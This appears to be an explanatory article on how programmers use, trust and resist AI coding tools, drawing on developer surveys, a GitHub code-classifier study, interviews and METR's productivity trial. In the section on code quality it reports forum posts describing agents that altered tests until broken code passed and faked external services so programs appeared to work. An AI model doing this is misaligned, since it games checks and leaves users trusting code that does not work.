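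In 2025 Stack Overflow also asked whether "vibe coding" was part of respondents' professional work. About 15% said it was, at least somewhat, and 78% said it wasn't. The answers hardly varied with age, with 15% of those aged 18 to 24 saying yes and 14% of those aged 55 to 64. This is weak evidence about delegation, because the survey defined vibe coding as generating software from prompts, which would include a developer who reads every line of the code.

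### Who answers the survey

Anyone can take the survey, and Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow promotes it mainly through its own website, blog and email list. The sample therefore consists of people who still pay attention to Stack Overflow, and there are fewer of them than before. The 2026 survey drew 30,903 responses in about six weeks. The 2025 survey drew 49,009 in under four weeks, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026).

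Random error is still less than one percentage point either way, even for the 2026 trust question, which 14,304 people answered. Changes in who takes the survey matter more. In 2026, 64% of respondents said they visited Stack Overflow less often for simple questions. Anyone who has replaced the site entirely with a chatbot may never see the survey, in which case the results understate both use and trust, by more each year. Within the survey, the share of participants who answered the trust question fell from 68% in 2025 to 46% in 2026, and strong feelings may again determine who keeps going.

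JetBrains, which makes programming software, tries to correct for some of this. Its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) covers 24,534 developers and weights their answers by geography, employment, programming language and use of JetBrains products. If a country supplies 5% of the respondents but has 10% of the world's developers, each answer from there counts double. Weighting can't correct for things nobody measured, such as enthusiasm, and JetBrains says its own users may have been more likely to respond. The choice of sample seems to matter a good deal. In Stack Overflow's April pulse survey, 59% of respondents used agents at all, while JetBrains found by mid-2026 that nine in ten used them weekly. Agents were spreading fast that spring, but probably not fast enough to explain the whole gap.

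### How to read the trust figures

The best-known result of the 2025 survey is that trust in AI fell. Stack Overflow (2025) found that 33% of respondents trusted the accuracy of the tools' output and 46% distrusted it, compared with 43% and 30% in 2024.

Stack Overflow's pages give different figures for the fall in trust. The 2025 tables add up to 33% who trusted the tools, the 2026 overview gives the 2025 figure as 31%, and *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (Stack Overflow, 2025) reports a drop from 40% to 29%. Those last two figures appear to count only people who "somewhat" trusted the tools (40.3% and 29.6%), leaving out the few who trusted them highly. Similarly, the headline of the 2023 press release gives 48% as the share who trusted the tools, but the answers add up to 42%.

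A bigger difficulty is that the earlier surveys seem to have left out the people least likely to trust AI. TechRepublic's *Stack Overflow's 2023 Developer Survey* (2023) attributes the 2023 trust figures to people who were using the tools or planning to. In 2024, 57% of the sample answered the trust question, according to Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), about what one would expect if only users saw it. In 2025 nearly everyone who answered the question about use also answered the one about trust, including some 5,000 people who didn't use AI tools and had no plans to.

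About 26,400 respondents used AI tools in 2025, and about 10,900 respondents, users or not, trusted them. If everyone who trusted the tools also used them, 41% of users trusted them. The real share must be somewhat lower, since a few non-users presumably trusted the tools too. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users and 30% of weekly users trusted them, so the share can't be much below 36%. If the 2024 question went only to users, trust among users fell by roughly 2 to 7 points, and the rest of the 10-point drop came from asking more skeptics.

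Favorable views may have fallen for the same reason. Between 2024 and 2025 the favorable share fell from 72% to 60%, and the unfavorable share rose 14 points, from 6% to 20%. In 2025, 16% of respondents had no intention of using the tools. Without them, the favorable share that year could have been as high as 71%. The smaller fall from 77% in 2023 to 72% in 2024 is harder to explain this way, and some programmers were surely disappointed. In 2025 two thirds of respondents complained of solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI-written code took more time.

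Then in 2026 trust appeared to recover spectacularly. Stack Overflow's overview reports that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in the tools' output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". But the company had replaced the question. In 2025 people placed themselves on a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". In 2026 they chose the statement that came closest to their view:

| Statement | Share |
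|---|---|
| Trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

The 87% is the sum of every answer except "do not trust it for most work tasks" and "not sure". A developer who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 and checks every line it writes could tick the first statement in 2026 and be counted as trusting AI, without having changed her mind. Someone who wanted to report low trust could instead add up only the two answers that accept AI for "many tasks", which gives 23%, or cite the 6.6% alone. None of these figures is comparable to the 33% from 2025. Stack Overflow could have measured the effect of the new wording by asking a random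 half of its respondents the old question.

Non-users are also scarce in the 2026 figures. If 17% of respondents used no AI tools, about 2,400 of the 14,304 people who answered the trust question should have been non-users. Only 74 chose the option for people who were unsure or didn't use AI, and even if everyone who distrusted AI for most tasks was a non-user, the total would be about 1,800. Many non-users either never saw the question or skipped it, which would raise the share who trust AI.

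The 48% is still the survey's most useful number on skill, because what a programmer can easily verify depends on what she knows. A veteran may see at a glance that a database query will be too slow, while a graduate sees only that it returns the right rows. Both can say that they trust the tool when they can check it, but the graduate may be wrong about having checked it. Ardan Labs, a company that trains programmers, suggests that developers rate AI highest for tasks with clear feedback, where they can run the code and test it. Tests can also help the graduate spot the slow query, provided they measure speed.

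### Whether experienced programmers are more skeptical

The 2025 survey is the best source on this because it divides respondents by years of work experience.

| 2025 respondents | Use AI tools | Use them daily | Favorable | Trust accuracy | Distrust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to code | 73% | 40% | 53% | 37% | 44% |
| 1–5 years | 85% | 56% | 63% | 34% | 43% |
| 5–10 years | 83% | 53% | 63% | 33% | 46% |
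| 10 or more years | 78% | 47% | 60% | 31% | 47% |

Experienced developers were the most skeptical group, as people often say, but by a small margin. The share who trusted the tools was three percentage points lower than among developers in their first five years, and the share who distrusted them was four points higher. Almost half of the experienced developers still used the tools every day.

Most of the small difference in trust between the most and least experienced groups could come from how often they use the tools. Daily users were 47% of the sample and 49% of them trusted the tools, which implies that only about 18% of everyone else did. The most experienced group had 8 points fewer daily users than the least experienced, and that alone would lower its trust by about 2.5 points. This doesn't show whether low use or distrust came first. Some people use AI less because they distrust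 it, and others distrust it because they have seldom used it or last tried it two years ago.

In 2023, 55% of learners used AI tools, compared with 44% of all respondents. By 2025, learners were less likely than respondents overall to use the tools, and they viewed them less favorably than any other group did. Yet they were also the most likely to trust the tools' accuracy highly (6%, against about 3% of professionals). That small group is a worry if beginners who rely on AI may not develop skills of their own, but the survey can't show whether the learners who trust the tools most also use them most.

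It is unclear whether experienced programmers remained more skeptical in 2026, because the overview and the announcement of that year's results report trust only for respondents as a whole. Stack Overflow publishes the individual answers, so anyone could settle the question by comparing respondents' trust answers with their years of experience. The closest published evidence is a pulse survey of almost 900 people that Stack Overflow designed with OpenAI and ran in February 2026. Early-career developers were still the most likely to use AI daily at work (68%), followed by mid-career (59%) and experienced developers (56%). When they wanted to learn something, 36% of early-career developers turned to AI first, while 30% of experienced developers turned first to technical documentation and 29% to AI.

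The gap in use lasted at least until early 2026. It looks wider than in 2025, at 12 points instead of 8, but with fewer than 900 respondents in three groups, either figure could be off by several points. In the April pulse survey, the pattern by seniority was reversed for agents. Software architects, who design systems and are usually among the more experienced people on a team, were more likely to use agents every day (52%) than developers were (40%). Agents write the code and leave the design to people, which may suit architects because their job was already mostly design.

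### Languages, countries and employers

AI use differs widely between programming communities, which averages across all programmers don't show. Programmers use C++ for games, browsers, trading systems and other software that must be fast, and much C++ code is old and complicated. In the latest annual survey of C++ developers, which drew more than 1,400 responses, 28% never used AI to write code and another 14% rarely did, according to TechRadar's *Programmers are starting to trust AI more*. The question covered only writing code, so the 28% can't be compared directly with the 17% in the Stack Overflow survey who used no AI tool at all. Respondents thought that AI did poorly on large C++ projects, safety-critical code and architectural decisions. They rated it well for making sense of unfamiliar or legacy code, which many C++ programmers often have to do. Some also objected to AI on ethical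 or environmental grounds.

The team behind Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains, surveyed 1,095 developers in 2025 and found that 88% used AI tools at least monthly, even though a flaw in such a program can let a thief empty it of money within minutes. The Solidity developers were about as wary of AI as other developers, with 45% saying they distrusted its output. The age of the codebase and the habits of the community may affect AI use more than the cost of a mistake does.

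Some employers decide for their staff whether they can use AI agents. In 2025, 28% of respondents to the Stack Overflow survey agreed that their company's IT or security department had strict rules that kept them from using agents. For those people, not using an agent is no evidence of attitude or skill. In the April 2026 survey, 28% of academic researchers used agents daily, compared with 50% of senior executives. Stack Overflow suggests that researchers lack the usual productivity goals and may worry more about accuracy. Executives also buy the tools, and many of them no longer write much code, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence about programming.

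Code is better evidence of differences between countries than self-reports, because people in different places find the survey through different channels.

### Counting AI-written code

In *Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues estimated how much of the code on GitHub was written by AI. GitHub is the largest website where programmers store and share code, and it keeps a dated record of every change. The researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to tell AI-written functions from human-written ones in the programming language Python. A function is a named block of code that does one job.

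Finding examples to train the classifier on was the hard part. An earlier version of the paper, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), describes the method. For human examples, the team mainly used functions from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. To get matching AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second write a new function from the description. Because both versions did the same job, the classifier had to learn differences in style. Given one AI-written and one human-written function it hadn't seen before, it rated the AI-written one as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time.

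They then ran it on more than 30 million contributions by 160,097 developers. By the end of 2024, AI was writing an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States, up from around 5% in 2022. The earlier version put the share at 30% in the United States, 24% in Germany, 23% in France, 22% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China. In Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code*, Wachs attributes the low figures for Russia and China to governments or the AI companies themselves blocking access to the leading models. Some Chinese programmers also keep their code on a rival site, Gitee, which the study didn't cover.

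This figure is consistent with the survey for the same year, in which 62% of respondents used AI tools. The survey measures the share of people rather than the share of code, so someone who has AI write one function in ten still counts as a user. The classifier avoids the survey's main weakness because it doesn't rely on people volunteering to take part or remembering what they used. However, it covers only public Python code, and programmers who learn from AI-written examples may come to write in the same style, which would inflate the count. The data also stop at the end of 2024, just before coding agents spread, so they describe people who were mostly using completion tools and chat assistants.

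The code records agree with the surveys on experience. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* (2026). The study measured experience by how long a person had been active on GitHub, so someone who had programmed for thirty years but opened an account last year would count as a beginner. Such errors probably make the gap look smaller than it is. In TokyoDev's *AI usage* (2025), a survey of developers in Japan, those who never generated code with AI had a median of 10 years' experience, and those who did so constantly had a median of 6. Because three sources with quite different flaws agree, it is fairly safe to say that newer programmers rely on the tools more.

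Early-career developers seem to get less out of AI tools than experienced ones. Daniotti and colleagues compared each programmer's output in quarters when that programmer used more AI with their output in other quarters. They estimated that by the end of 2024, AI use had raised the number of contributions by 3.6%. All of the measurable gain went to experienced developers, who also moved more readily into new areas of programming. The researchers didn't assign the tools at random, and a programmer might start using AI just as a busy project begins, so the 3.6% could partly reflect the project. The number of contributions is also a crude measure of output.

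Still, the difference by experience fits the idea that programmers need to be able to judge code before the tool is much use to them. It could also mean that beginners used the tool to finish the same exercises with less effort, without producing more. In that case, some of the work it saved them may have been practice that would have built their skills.

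## Why some programmers resist the tools

Many programmers who don't use AI coding tools have no objection to them. Giray, Demirörs and colleagues surveyed 204 software professionals in 38 countries between May and November 2025 for *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025). About a fifth didn't use the tools, and 38 of them gave reasons. The most common reason, given by about nine, was a lack of time or of the skills to get started. About eight saw no need. Four didn't know about the tools or what they could do, and another four worked under rules that restricted use of the tools.

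Resistance is a deliberate choice to refuse, limit or oppose the tools. A programmer who lets an agent write tests but keeps it away from payment code is limiting it, and maintainers who reject AI-written contributions to their project are opposing it. Usage figures are a poor measure of resistance, because programmers who don't use the tools may just not have got round to trying them, and those who use them all day may do so only because their employer expects it.

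A second survey reached more people with objections. For *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025), O'Brien, Parker and colleagues questioned 868 scientists who write programs for their research, nearly all of them in the United States, in July and August 2025. Those who had never tried the tools, or had tried them and given up, could explain why in their own words, and 210 did. Two researchers sorted the answers into themes, and an answer could fall under more than one.

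| Reason for not using the tools | Scientists who program (210 answers) | Software professionals (38 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to learn or stay self-reliant | 21% | under 10% |
| Ethical objections | 21% | under 10% |
| No need | 20% | 21% |
| Tools don't save time | 20% | no such category |
| Output not good enough | 19% | 19% |
| Doesn't know the tools | 9% | 10% |
| Security or privacy | 5% | 13% |
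| No time to learn them (for professionals, no time or skills) | 4% | 23% |
| Enjoys writing code | 4% | no such category |
| Rules or regulations | no such category | 10% |

The gap on self-reliance makes sense, because more than a third of the scientists were graduate students and many were still learning to program. Professionals may worry about their skills and use the tools anyway. The right-hand column is weak evidence, though, since "under 10%" of 38 people means three at most. Giray and colleagues report the 23% with an interval less than one percentage point wide, which they say describes only variation within their sample. A standard calculation from nine people in 38 gives about 13% to 39%, and even that assumes a random sample, whereas both teams recruited largely through their own networks and mailing lists.

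Most other evidence on resistance comes from interviews and forum posts, which can show what reasons people have and how one reason leads to another, but not how common a view is. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, analysed 1,154 posts from 15 collections of discussions on Reddit and Hacker News, two sites where programmers discuss their work. They found these in September 2025 by searching for "AI slop", a term for low-quality material produced in bulk with AI. People who use the term already have a low opinion of the material, and the researchers dropped one thread because it was about using AI successfully. About a quarter of the posts they labelled blamed incentives such as cost-cutting, but this doesn't mean that a quarter of programmers do, and the researchers don't claim that it does.

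### Whether the code is good enough

Many complaints are about code that looks right but isn't. One poster in the "slop" discussions described an agent that invented external services and wrote stand-ins for them, so the program appeared to connect to real services. Others had seen agents alter tests until broken code passed, or leave out most of the checks on what a user is allowed to do. A scientist in O'Brien and colleagues' survey lost hours to a command that ChatGPT had made up.

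Programmers who like the tools usually reply that the critics gave up too soon. The best evidence for this is *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2025), a study of 54 developers at a large software company. The researchers used activity logs to find 27 pairs of teammates with the same manager, role and main programming language, one of whom used GitHub Copilot much more than the other. Over eight weeks, the frequent users used it on a median of 33 days and the others on 5.5. Both groups ran into bad output. One infrequent user had an agent make similar changes to 15 files, got errors when he tried to compile the result, and went back to doing it by hand. His teammate had also struggled at first, when she typed a few words as if into a search engine. She got better answers once she explained what she wanted, what she had tried and how it had failed.

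So some complaints about quality probably reflect a person's first weeks with a tool. The study can't show how many, because programmers may keep using the tool when it suits their tasks, which differ even among teammates. The logs counted only Copilot, so a heavy user of another product could be mistaken for a skeptic. Five of the nine researchers worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

Whether the tools' code is good enough is a question of fact. These complaints all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents probably avoid some of the problems, though they may still have trouble with large, old C++ projects.

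### Who pays for the review

A contributor can generate a large change in minutes with an AI tool, but someone else has to find out whether it works. This burden is heaviest for open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to use, accept changes from strangers, and often rely on volunteers to check each change before it goes in. In January 2026 curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, ended its payments for security reports after AI-generated reports had taken up its maintainers' time without revealing real faults. Paid reviewers complain too. One poster in the discussions that Baltes and colleagues studied said their team had six reviewers and 30 proposed changes a day.

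Some projects have banned the tools. Zig, a programming language, has the strictest well-known ban. Its *Code of Conduct* forbids contributors to use language models for code, prose, spelling corrections, translation or finding bugs. They also may not brainstorm with a chatbot and post the results in their own words, or discuss chatbots in the project's spaces. Contributors who don't write English can post in their own language and let readers translate. A draft rule for musl, a library that many Linux systems depend on, rested on the similar judgment that untangling a tool's inventions is a much worse burden than making sense of a foreign language (zyxhere, 2025, quoting the draft on the project's mailing list).

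In *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (Cro, 2026), Loris Cro, who looks after the community at the Zig Software Foundation, defends the ban by arguing that a newcomer's first contribution is seldom worth the time it takes to review. Maintainers spend that time in the hope that the person will become a trusted colleague. Cro compares this with poker, where a good player studies the opponent as well as the cards, and he credits this way of thinking with bringing the project a huge amount of value over time. By this argument, reviewing even a flawless patch is a poor use of time if the contributor learned nothing by submitting it, and better models won't change that.

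The ban can keep useful changes out of Zig. The developers of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, maintain their own version of Zig, and they changed it to make Bun compile four times as fast. Willison (2026) reports that they don't plan to offer the change back because Zig would refuse AI-written code. A Zig developer said the team would have turned down that patch anyway because of what it implied for the language. Willison, a developer who uses AI tools heavily, still thought Cro's argument was the best he had seen for a blanket ban.

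Programmers who favour the tools mostly want to hold people responsible instead. The *AI Usage Policy* of webpack, a project that packages JavaScript for websites, lets contributors use any tool as long as they read everything before asking anyone else to and can answer questions about it. Some of the Reddit posters suggested refusing changes of more than 500 lines. Supporters of the tools can also point to curl itself, whose lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, in October 2025 praised a researcher who had used AI tools to find dozens of real faults, which the project then fixed. The researcher knew enough to tell the real faults from the false ones.

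A rule like webpack's would deal with careless contributors if they obeyed it, but people who submit code they haven't read may not read the policy. A ban is no easier to enforce, because reviewers often suspect AI use but can't prove it, though it does spare them arguments about how carefully someone checked the code. Unread contributions take up reviewers' time, but whether a project should care more about gaining future colleagues than about getting patches now depends on what its members want the project to be.

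### Learning and self-reliance

The scientists who wanted to stay self-reliant gave two kinds of reason. Some predicted that they wouldn't learn if a tool wrote their code, a prediction that experiments can test. Others preferred to understand their own programs, a preference that doesn't depend on whether the tools harm learning. One of them would rather spend time learning to code than debugging what an AI had written.

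In *Stack Underflow* (2026), an essay for the magazine *The New Atlantis*, Jarett Malouf writes that he has programmed for over a decade and now hands much of his job at a big technology company to an AI agent. He pastes in colleagues' questions, and during meetings he types questions to it so that he can reply intelligently. He compares himself to a stenographer and a puppet. Partly for fun, he took a coding test. He knew how to solve the problem and could have taught the solution, but he couldn't write it in Java and gave up.

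This is about as clear as one person's report of skill loss can be, but it covers only him, and he has no earlier test score for comparison. He lost skill at writing code but seems to have kept his grasp of the design. He describes the same habits in his colleagues. He also still uses the tools, so being alarmed about skill loss is evidently separate from refusing to use AI.

Other programmers limit their use of the tools to protect their skills. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company about a year after it began promoting AI. One lead engineer started each day by coding by hand. A test engineer tried to solve problems before consulting the tool, and the only junior engineer in the group delegated less for fear of forgetting things. Nobody has tested whether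 these habits work, though they resemble the manual flying that regulators recommend to pilots.

The usual replies to worries about losing skills are that people can also learn from AI and that some skills aren't worth keeping. These replies apply better to experienced programmers than to beginners. A Hacker News commenter called the beginner's position a catch-22, because beginners need experience to use AI well but can't get it if AI does their work.

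### Craft and identity

Some programmers object even when the code is good and their skills are intact, because writing code was the part of the job they liked. Alami and colleagues found this in all ten software engineers they interviewed at a Danish company they call SoftHouse. One said he used to be an engineer who wrote code and had become one "who prompts an AI and then reads the code". Another said the finished product no longer felt like something he had made. A third had taken pride in moving around a codebase quickly with keyboard shortcuts, a skill that hardly mattered anymore.

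Ten out of ten is striking, but the threshold for counting someone was low. Alami and colleagues counted a person who made at least one relevant remark in an interview averaging about 50 minutes, and they asked everyone how they felt about the change to their role. The participants volunteered through the director of the company's AI program, who was one of the 21. Nearly all had at least ten years in the industry, so they had formed their sense of what a programmer does before the tools existed. Twelve of them read a draft of the findings and broadly agreed.

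Comparing jobs is more informative. Craft identity was a concern for one of the three software architects and for none of the three testers or five managers. Alami and colleagues suggest that people feel the loss when AI takes over the activity in which they exercise their expertise. Engineers write code, while testers judge it and architects plan it, so the tools take over less of the testers' and architects' work. With such small groups, this is only a plausible idea, and one of the architects had mixed feelings. He called himself "just a prompt monkey" and said AI was taking away the fun parts, but he was delighted to have "a developer in my back pocket" for building prototypes.

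Reviewing code also has low status among programmers. Melegati (2026), in *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals*, cites a survey of 220 software professionals in four countries, in which a common complaint about testing careers was that testers are second-class citizens. If developers now spend their days testing an agent's output, they are moving into work their profession has long looked down on. Melegati also summarises interviews with 11 engineers at one company, in which juniors felt that AI threatened their ownership of the work and seniors their control over the code.

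Hobbies show the role of craft more clearly than jobs do, because salaries and managers aren't involved. Some hobbyists rebuild the source code of old video games from the finished programs, which used to take teams of volunteers years. AI agents are very good at this, since a computer can check the rebuilt program against the original. In October 2026, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...*, the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. The agents helped people who wanted the source code, but they removed the reason to take part for those who had enjoyed working it out together.

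Programmers who favour the tools often say that they became programmers to build things, and now they can build more. Enjoyment seems to matter for them too. Calefato, Pajonk and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use*, surveyed 154 developers at small and medium-sized Italian firms and found that those who enjoyed the tools were more likely to want to keep using them. The feeling that AI improved their work was more strongly linked to wanting to continue. Since the study covered people who had already taken up the tools, it can't show how many others tried them and didn't enjoy them.

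Programmers who like writing code and those who like having finished programs want different things from the same job, so neither group can prove the other wrong. A study showing that agents double output would not answer the first group's objection, though it might well persuade their employers.

### Control at work

SoftHouse never formally required its staff to use AI, but it defined five levels of "AI maturity", from novice to fully agentic, and made clear that it hoped people would climb them. A lead engineer said the company was pushing his department toward level 4. A test manager found it offensive to have her maturity measured when the news was full of layoffs, and assumed that her colleagues were also using AI partly out of fear. A business unit head, however, cited a developer who hadn't written a line of code in a month as a sign of progress.

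Other companies have been blunter. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, head of the online-shopping company Shopify, told staff that using AI was now a basic expectation and would count in performance reviews. That August Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had given engineers a few days to start using AI coding tools and had fired some who failed to do so without a good reason.

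Such rules can lead people to comply only for show. A programmer whose manager counts the days on which she uses an assistant can ask it something trivial each morning. In a 2025 survey by the recruiter Howdy.com, about one in six US workers said they sometimes pretended to use AI. The survey covered many occupations, so it is only weak evidence about programmers, but it gives a reason to distrust usage counts at companies that reward use.

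Using AI can also lower colleagues' opinion of a programmer. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) asked 1,026 engineers at a technology company to assess the same piece of Python code. Those who believed its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average. The penalty was 13% when they thought the author was a woman and 6% when they thought it was a man. Engineers who didn't use AI themselves gave the harshest ratings.

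Part of the penalty may be sensible, because good code is weaker evidence of its author's ability if a tool did some of the work. But that can't explain why the penalty was twice as large for women who had the same help. Whatever the raters' motives, the effect on behavior is likely to be the same, because an engineer who expects to look less able has a reason to avoid the tools or hide them. Some people at SoftHouse kept quiet about their experiments because they feared their colleagues' judgment or weren't sure the rules allowed the experiments. A programmer may therefore have to look like an AI user to her manager but not to her reviewers.

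Supporters of pressure from management argue that developers need it to get through the frustrating first weeks. Miller and colleagues found some support for this. One developer who had stalled tried again after more messages from management, and a team found it very helpful to watch a colleague build a screen component with an agent. But many developers said that managers expected quick gains and gave them no time to learn, so the pressure to be productive kept them from learning the skills that would have made them more productive. Among the Italian developers, support from colleagues and the organization had no significant link with wanting to continue using the tools, but their use was voluntary, whereas at Coinbase it is mandatory.

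On this evidence, encouragement with time and examples seems to work better than mandating a target. Whether an employer should decide how a skilled person does her work is a question of values rather than fact, and people in other trades debated it long before software.

SoftHouse missed its goal of getting half of its engineers to use the tools within a year. Alami and colleagues found little opposition to AI itself, and more to the way the company introduced it. The researchers attributed the shortfall mainly to clients' and regulators' restrictions, a lack of useful applications in some roles, and the demands of ordinary work.

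### Ethics and law

The scientists cited ethical objections as often as self-reliance, with 45 answers each. About 25 of the ethical answers concerned the environment and 24 the conduct of AI companies, with some people mentioning both. One respondent thought the little time AI would save wasn't worth the harm to the environment and society. Others considered it theft to train AI on people's work without permission.

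Some programmers object to the tools' environmental impact, which is partly a factual question. In August 2025 Google estimated that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours of energy, about what a microwave oven uses in a second. Defenders of the tools cite figures like this one, but a coding agent may make hundreds of long requests in an afternoon, so a chatbot's figure is a poor estimate of a programmer's energy use. Better measurement can't settle how much harm is acceptable for a given benefit.

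Legal worries have led to formal rules. NetBSD, a free operating system, has long refused "tainted" code, meaning code whose origin or license is in doubt. In May 2024 it extended the rule to code generated by language models. According to NetBSD's *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024), developers must presume that such code is tainted and may add it only with prior written approval from the project's core group. Hackaday's *NetBSD Bans AI Generated Code From Commits* (2024) explains that a model trained on millions of lines of other people's code might reproduce some of it, and NetBSD could end up distributing code that its license doesn't cover.

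Gentoo, a version of Linux, went further a month earlier. Górny (2024) announced that its council had voted unanimously to forbid any contribution made with the help of AI language tools. Gentoo's *AI policy* (2024) gives three reasons: the law on generated material is unsettled and might weaken Gentoo's own copyright; the tools produce plausible nonsense that people must weed out; and the industry behind them infringes copyright, uses a great deal of energy and water, and harms workers. The wording was unchanged in August 2025, when zyxhere quoted it to musl's developers. Gentoo still distributes AI programs and software that other people wrote with AI. The council can also reconsider the ban if someone makes the case for a tool without these problems.

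The law has developed since then but hasn't settled the matter. In June 2025 a US federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Open-source licenses raise other questions, such as whether a model's output must credit the programmers whose code it was trained on. The US Copyright Office has said that people can't claim copyright in material that a machine generated from a prompt alone, which supports one of Gentoo's fears. Programmers who favour the tools reply that a human can also copy code from memory, and that a contributor who reviews and rewrites a model's output has a good claim to be its author. NetBSD's rule allows for this view because the core group can approve a particular piece of code, while Zig's rule has no exceptions.

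### Programmers who changed their minds

Some well-known programmers were reluctant to use the tools at first but changed their minds. Kent Beck, who popularized writing tests before code, put off trying ChatGPT until April 2023. After trying it, he announced that 90% of his skills had lost their value, that the other 10% had become vastly more useful, and that he would have to adjust.

David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, said in a July 2025 podcast that he could feel the competence draining out of his fingers when he let AI write his code. By January 2026 he was recommending agents. He wrote that the models had improved, but that it mattered more that agents could now run commands and use other software. Neither reason addresses his earlier concern about losing skill.

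The most careful account comes from Mitchell Hashimoto, a founder of the software company HashiCorp, in *My AI Adoption Journey* (2026). He disliked working through a chatbot and got little from his first attempts with an agent. So for a while he did his work twice, first by hand and then by getting an agent to match the result without seeing his solution. He found this excruciating, but it taught him which tasks to hand over and how to let the agent check its own work. He now gives it jobs he is almost sure it will get right and works on something else in the meantime.

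People who publicly change their minds in favour of the tools are as unrepresentative as people who complain about slop. They have an audience and a story to tell, while a scientist who tries ChatGPT, finds an invented command and goes back to the manual doesn't write an essay about it. All three men also had decades of experience that helped them judge the output, so their change of mind is poor evidence about what a beginner should do.

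Hashimoto accepts that he won't build skill in the tasks he delegates, but he expects to keep building it in the tasks he does himself. He also says he doesn't care whether AI is here to stay, because he programs for love of the craft.

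## Trials of how fast experienced programmers work with AI

About a fifth of the scientists who told O'Brien and colleagues why they didn't use AI coding tools said the tools don't save time. A randomised trial that METR ran with 16 developers between February and June 2025 appeared to confirm this (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers typically had more than ten years' experience. They worked on their own open-source projects, which they had known for five years on average and which averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

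Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether generative AI would be allowed on each job. When it was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers finished each job as usual, including any corrections a colleague asked for in review, and reported how long it took. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they completed 246 jobs averaging two hours each.

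A coin flip decided the condition for each task, so every developer worked both with and without AI, and differences in speed between developers couldn't be mistaken for an effect of AI. Listing the tasks beforehand kept them the same under both conditions. Otherwise, developers using AI might have appeared to produce more only because they wrote longer code or split one change into three.

The researchers expressed the result as a percentage change in time:

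$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

Tasks took an estimated 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the researchers adjusted for this because, by chance, the tasks with AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. With only 16 people, the data fit anything from almost no effect to a severe slowdown, but not the large time saving that everyone had expected.

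### Felt speed and measured speed

The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, a job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. Forecasts by 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists, who were offered money for accuracy, were further off, with predicted savings of 39% and 38%.

The developers could generally tell a long job from a short one. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect match), but they misjudged how AI changed those times. The actual times were also self-reported, though each covered a single job the developer had just finished, and the researchers had screen recordings of many of those jobs.

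In the recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working this way took less effort, which may be why the work felt shorter than it was, though nobody tested this directly.

Programmers' own reports of speed are therefore poor evidence, whether they say AI speeds them up or slows them down. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as a dashboard that takes an hour instead of a week but hardly matters to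 the project.

Those respondents also estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the survey is better evidence that a gap persists between perceived and measured gains than of how large the true gain is.

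### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible causes and found some evidence for five. They warn that the trial was too small to prove any of them.

The developers knew their code very well, and AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and old, and developers reported that AI did worse in them. The models also lacked unwritten knowledge, such as which odd-looking function other programs depend on. The models' output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they accepted.

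Over-optimism is the most interesting cause of the slowdown, because developers who knew that AI was slowing them down could have stopped using it. But in the recorded tasks where AI was allowed, they used it about 84% of the time. A few said they had overused it because of the experiment, though those who reported normal use slowed down about as much.

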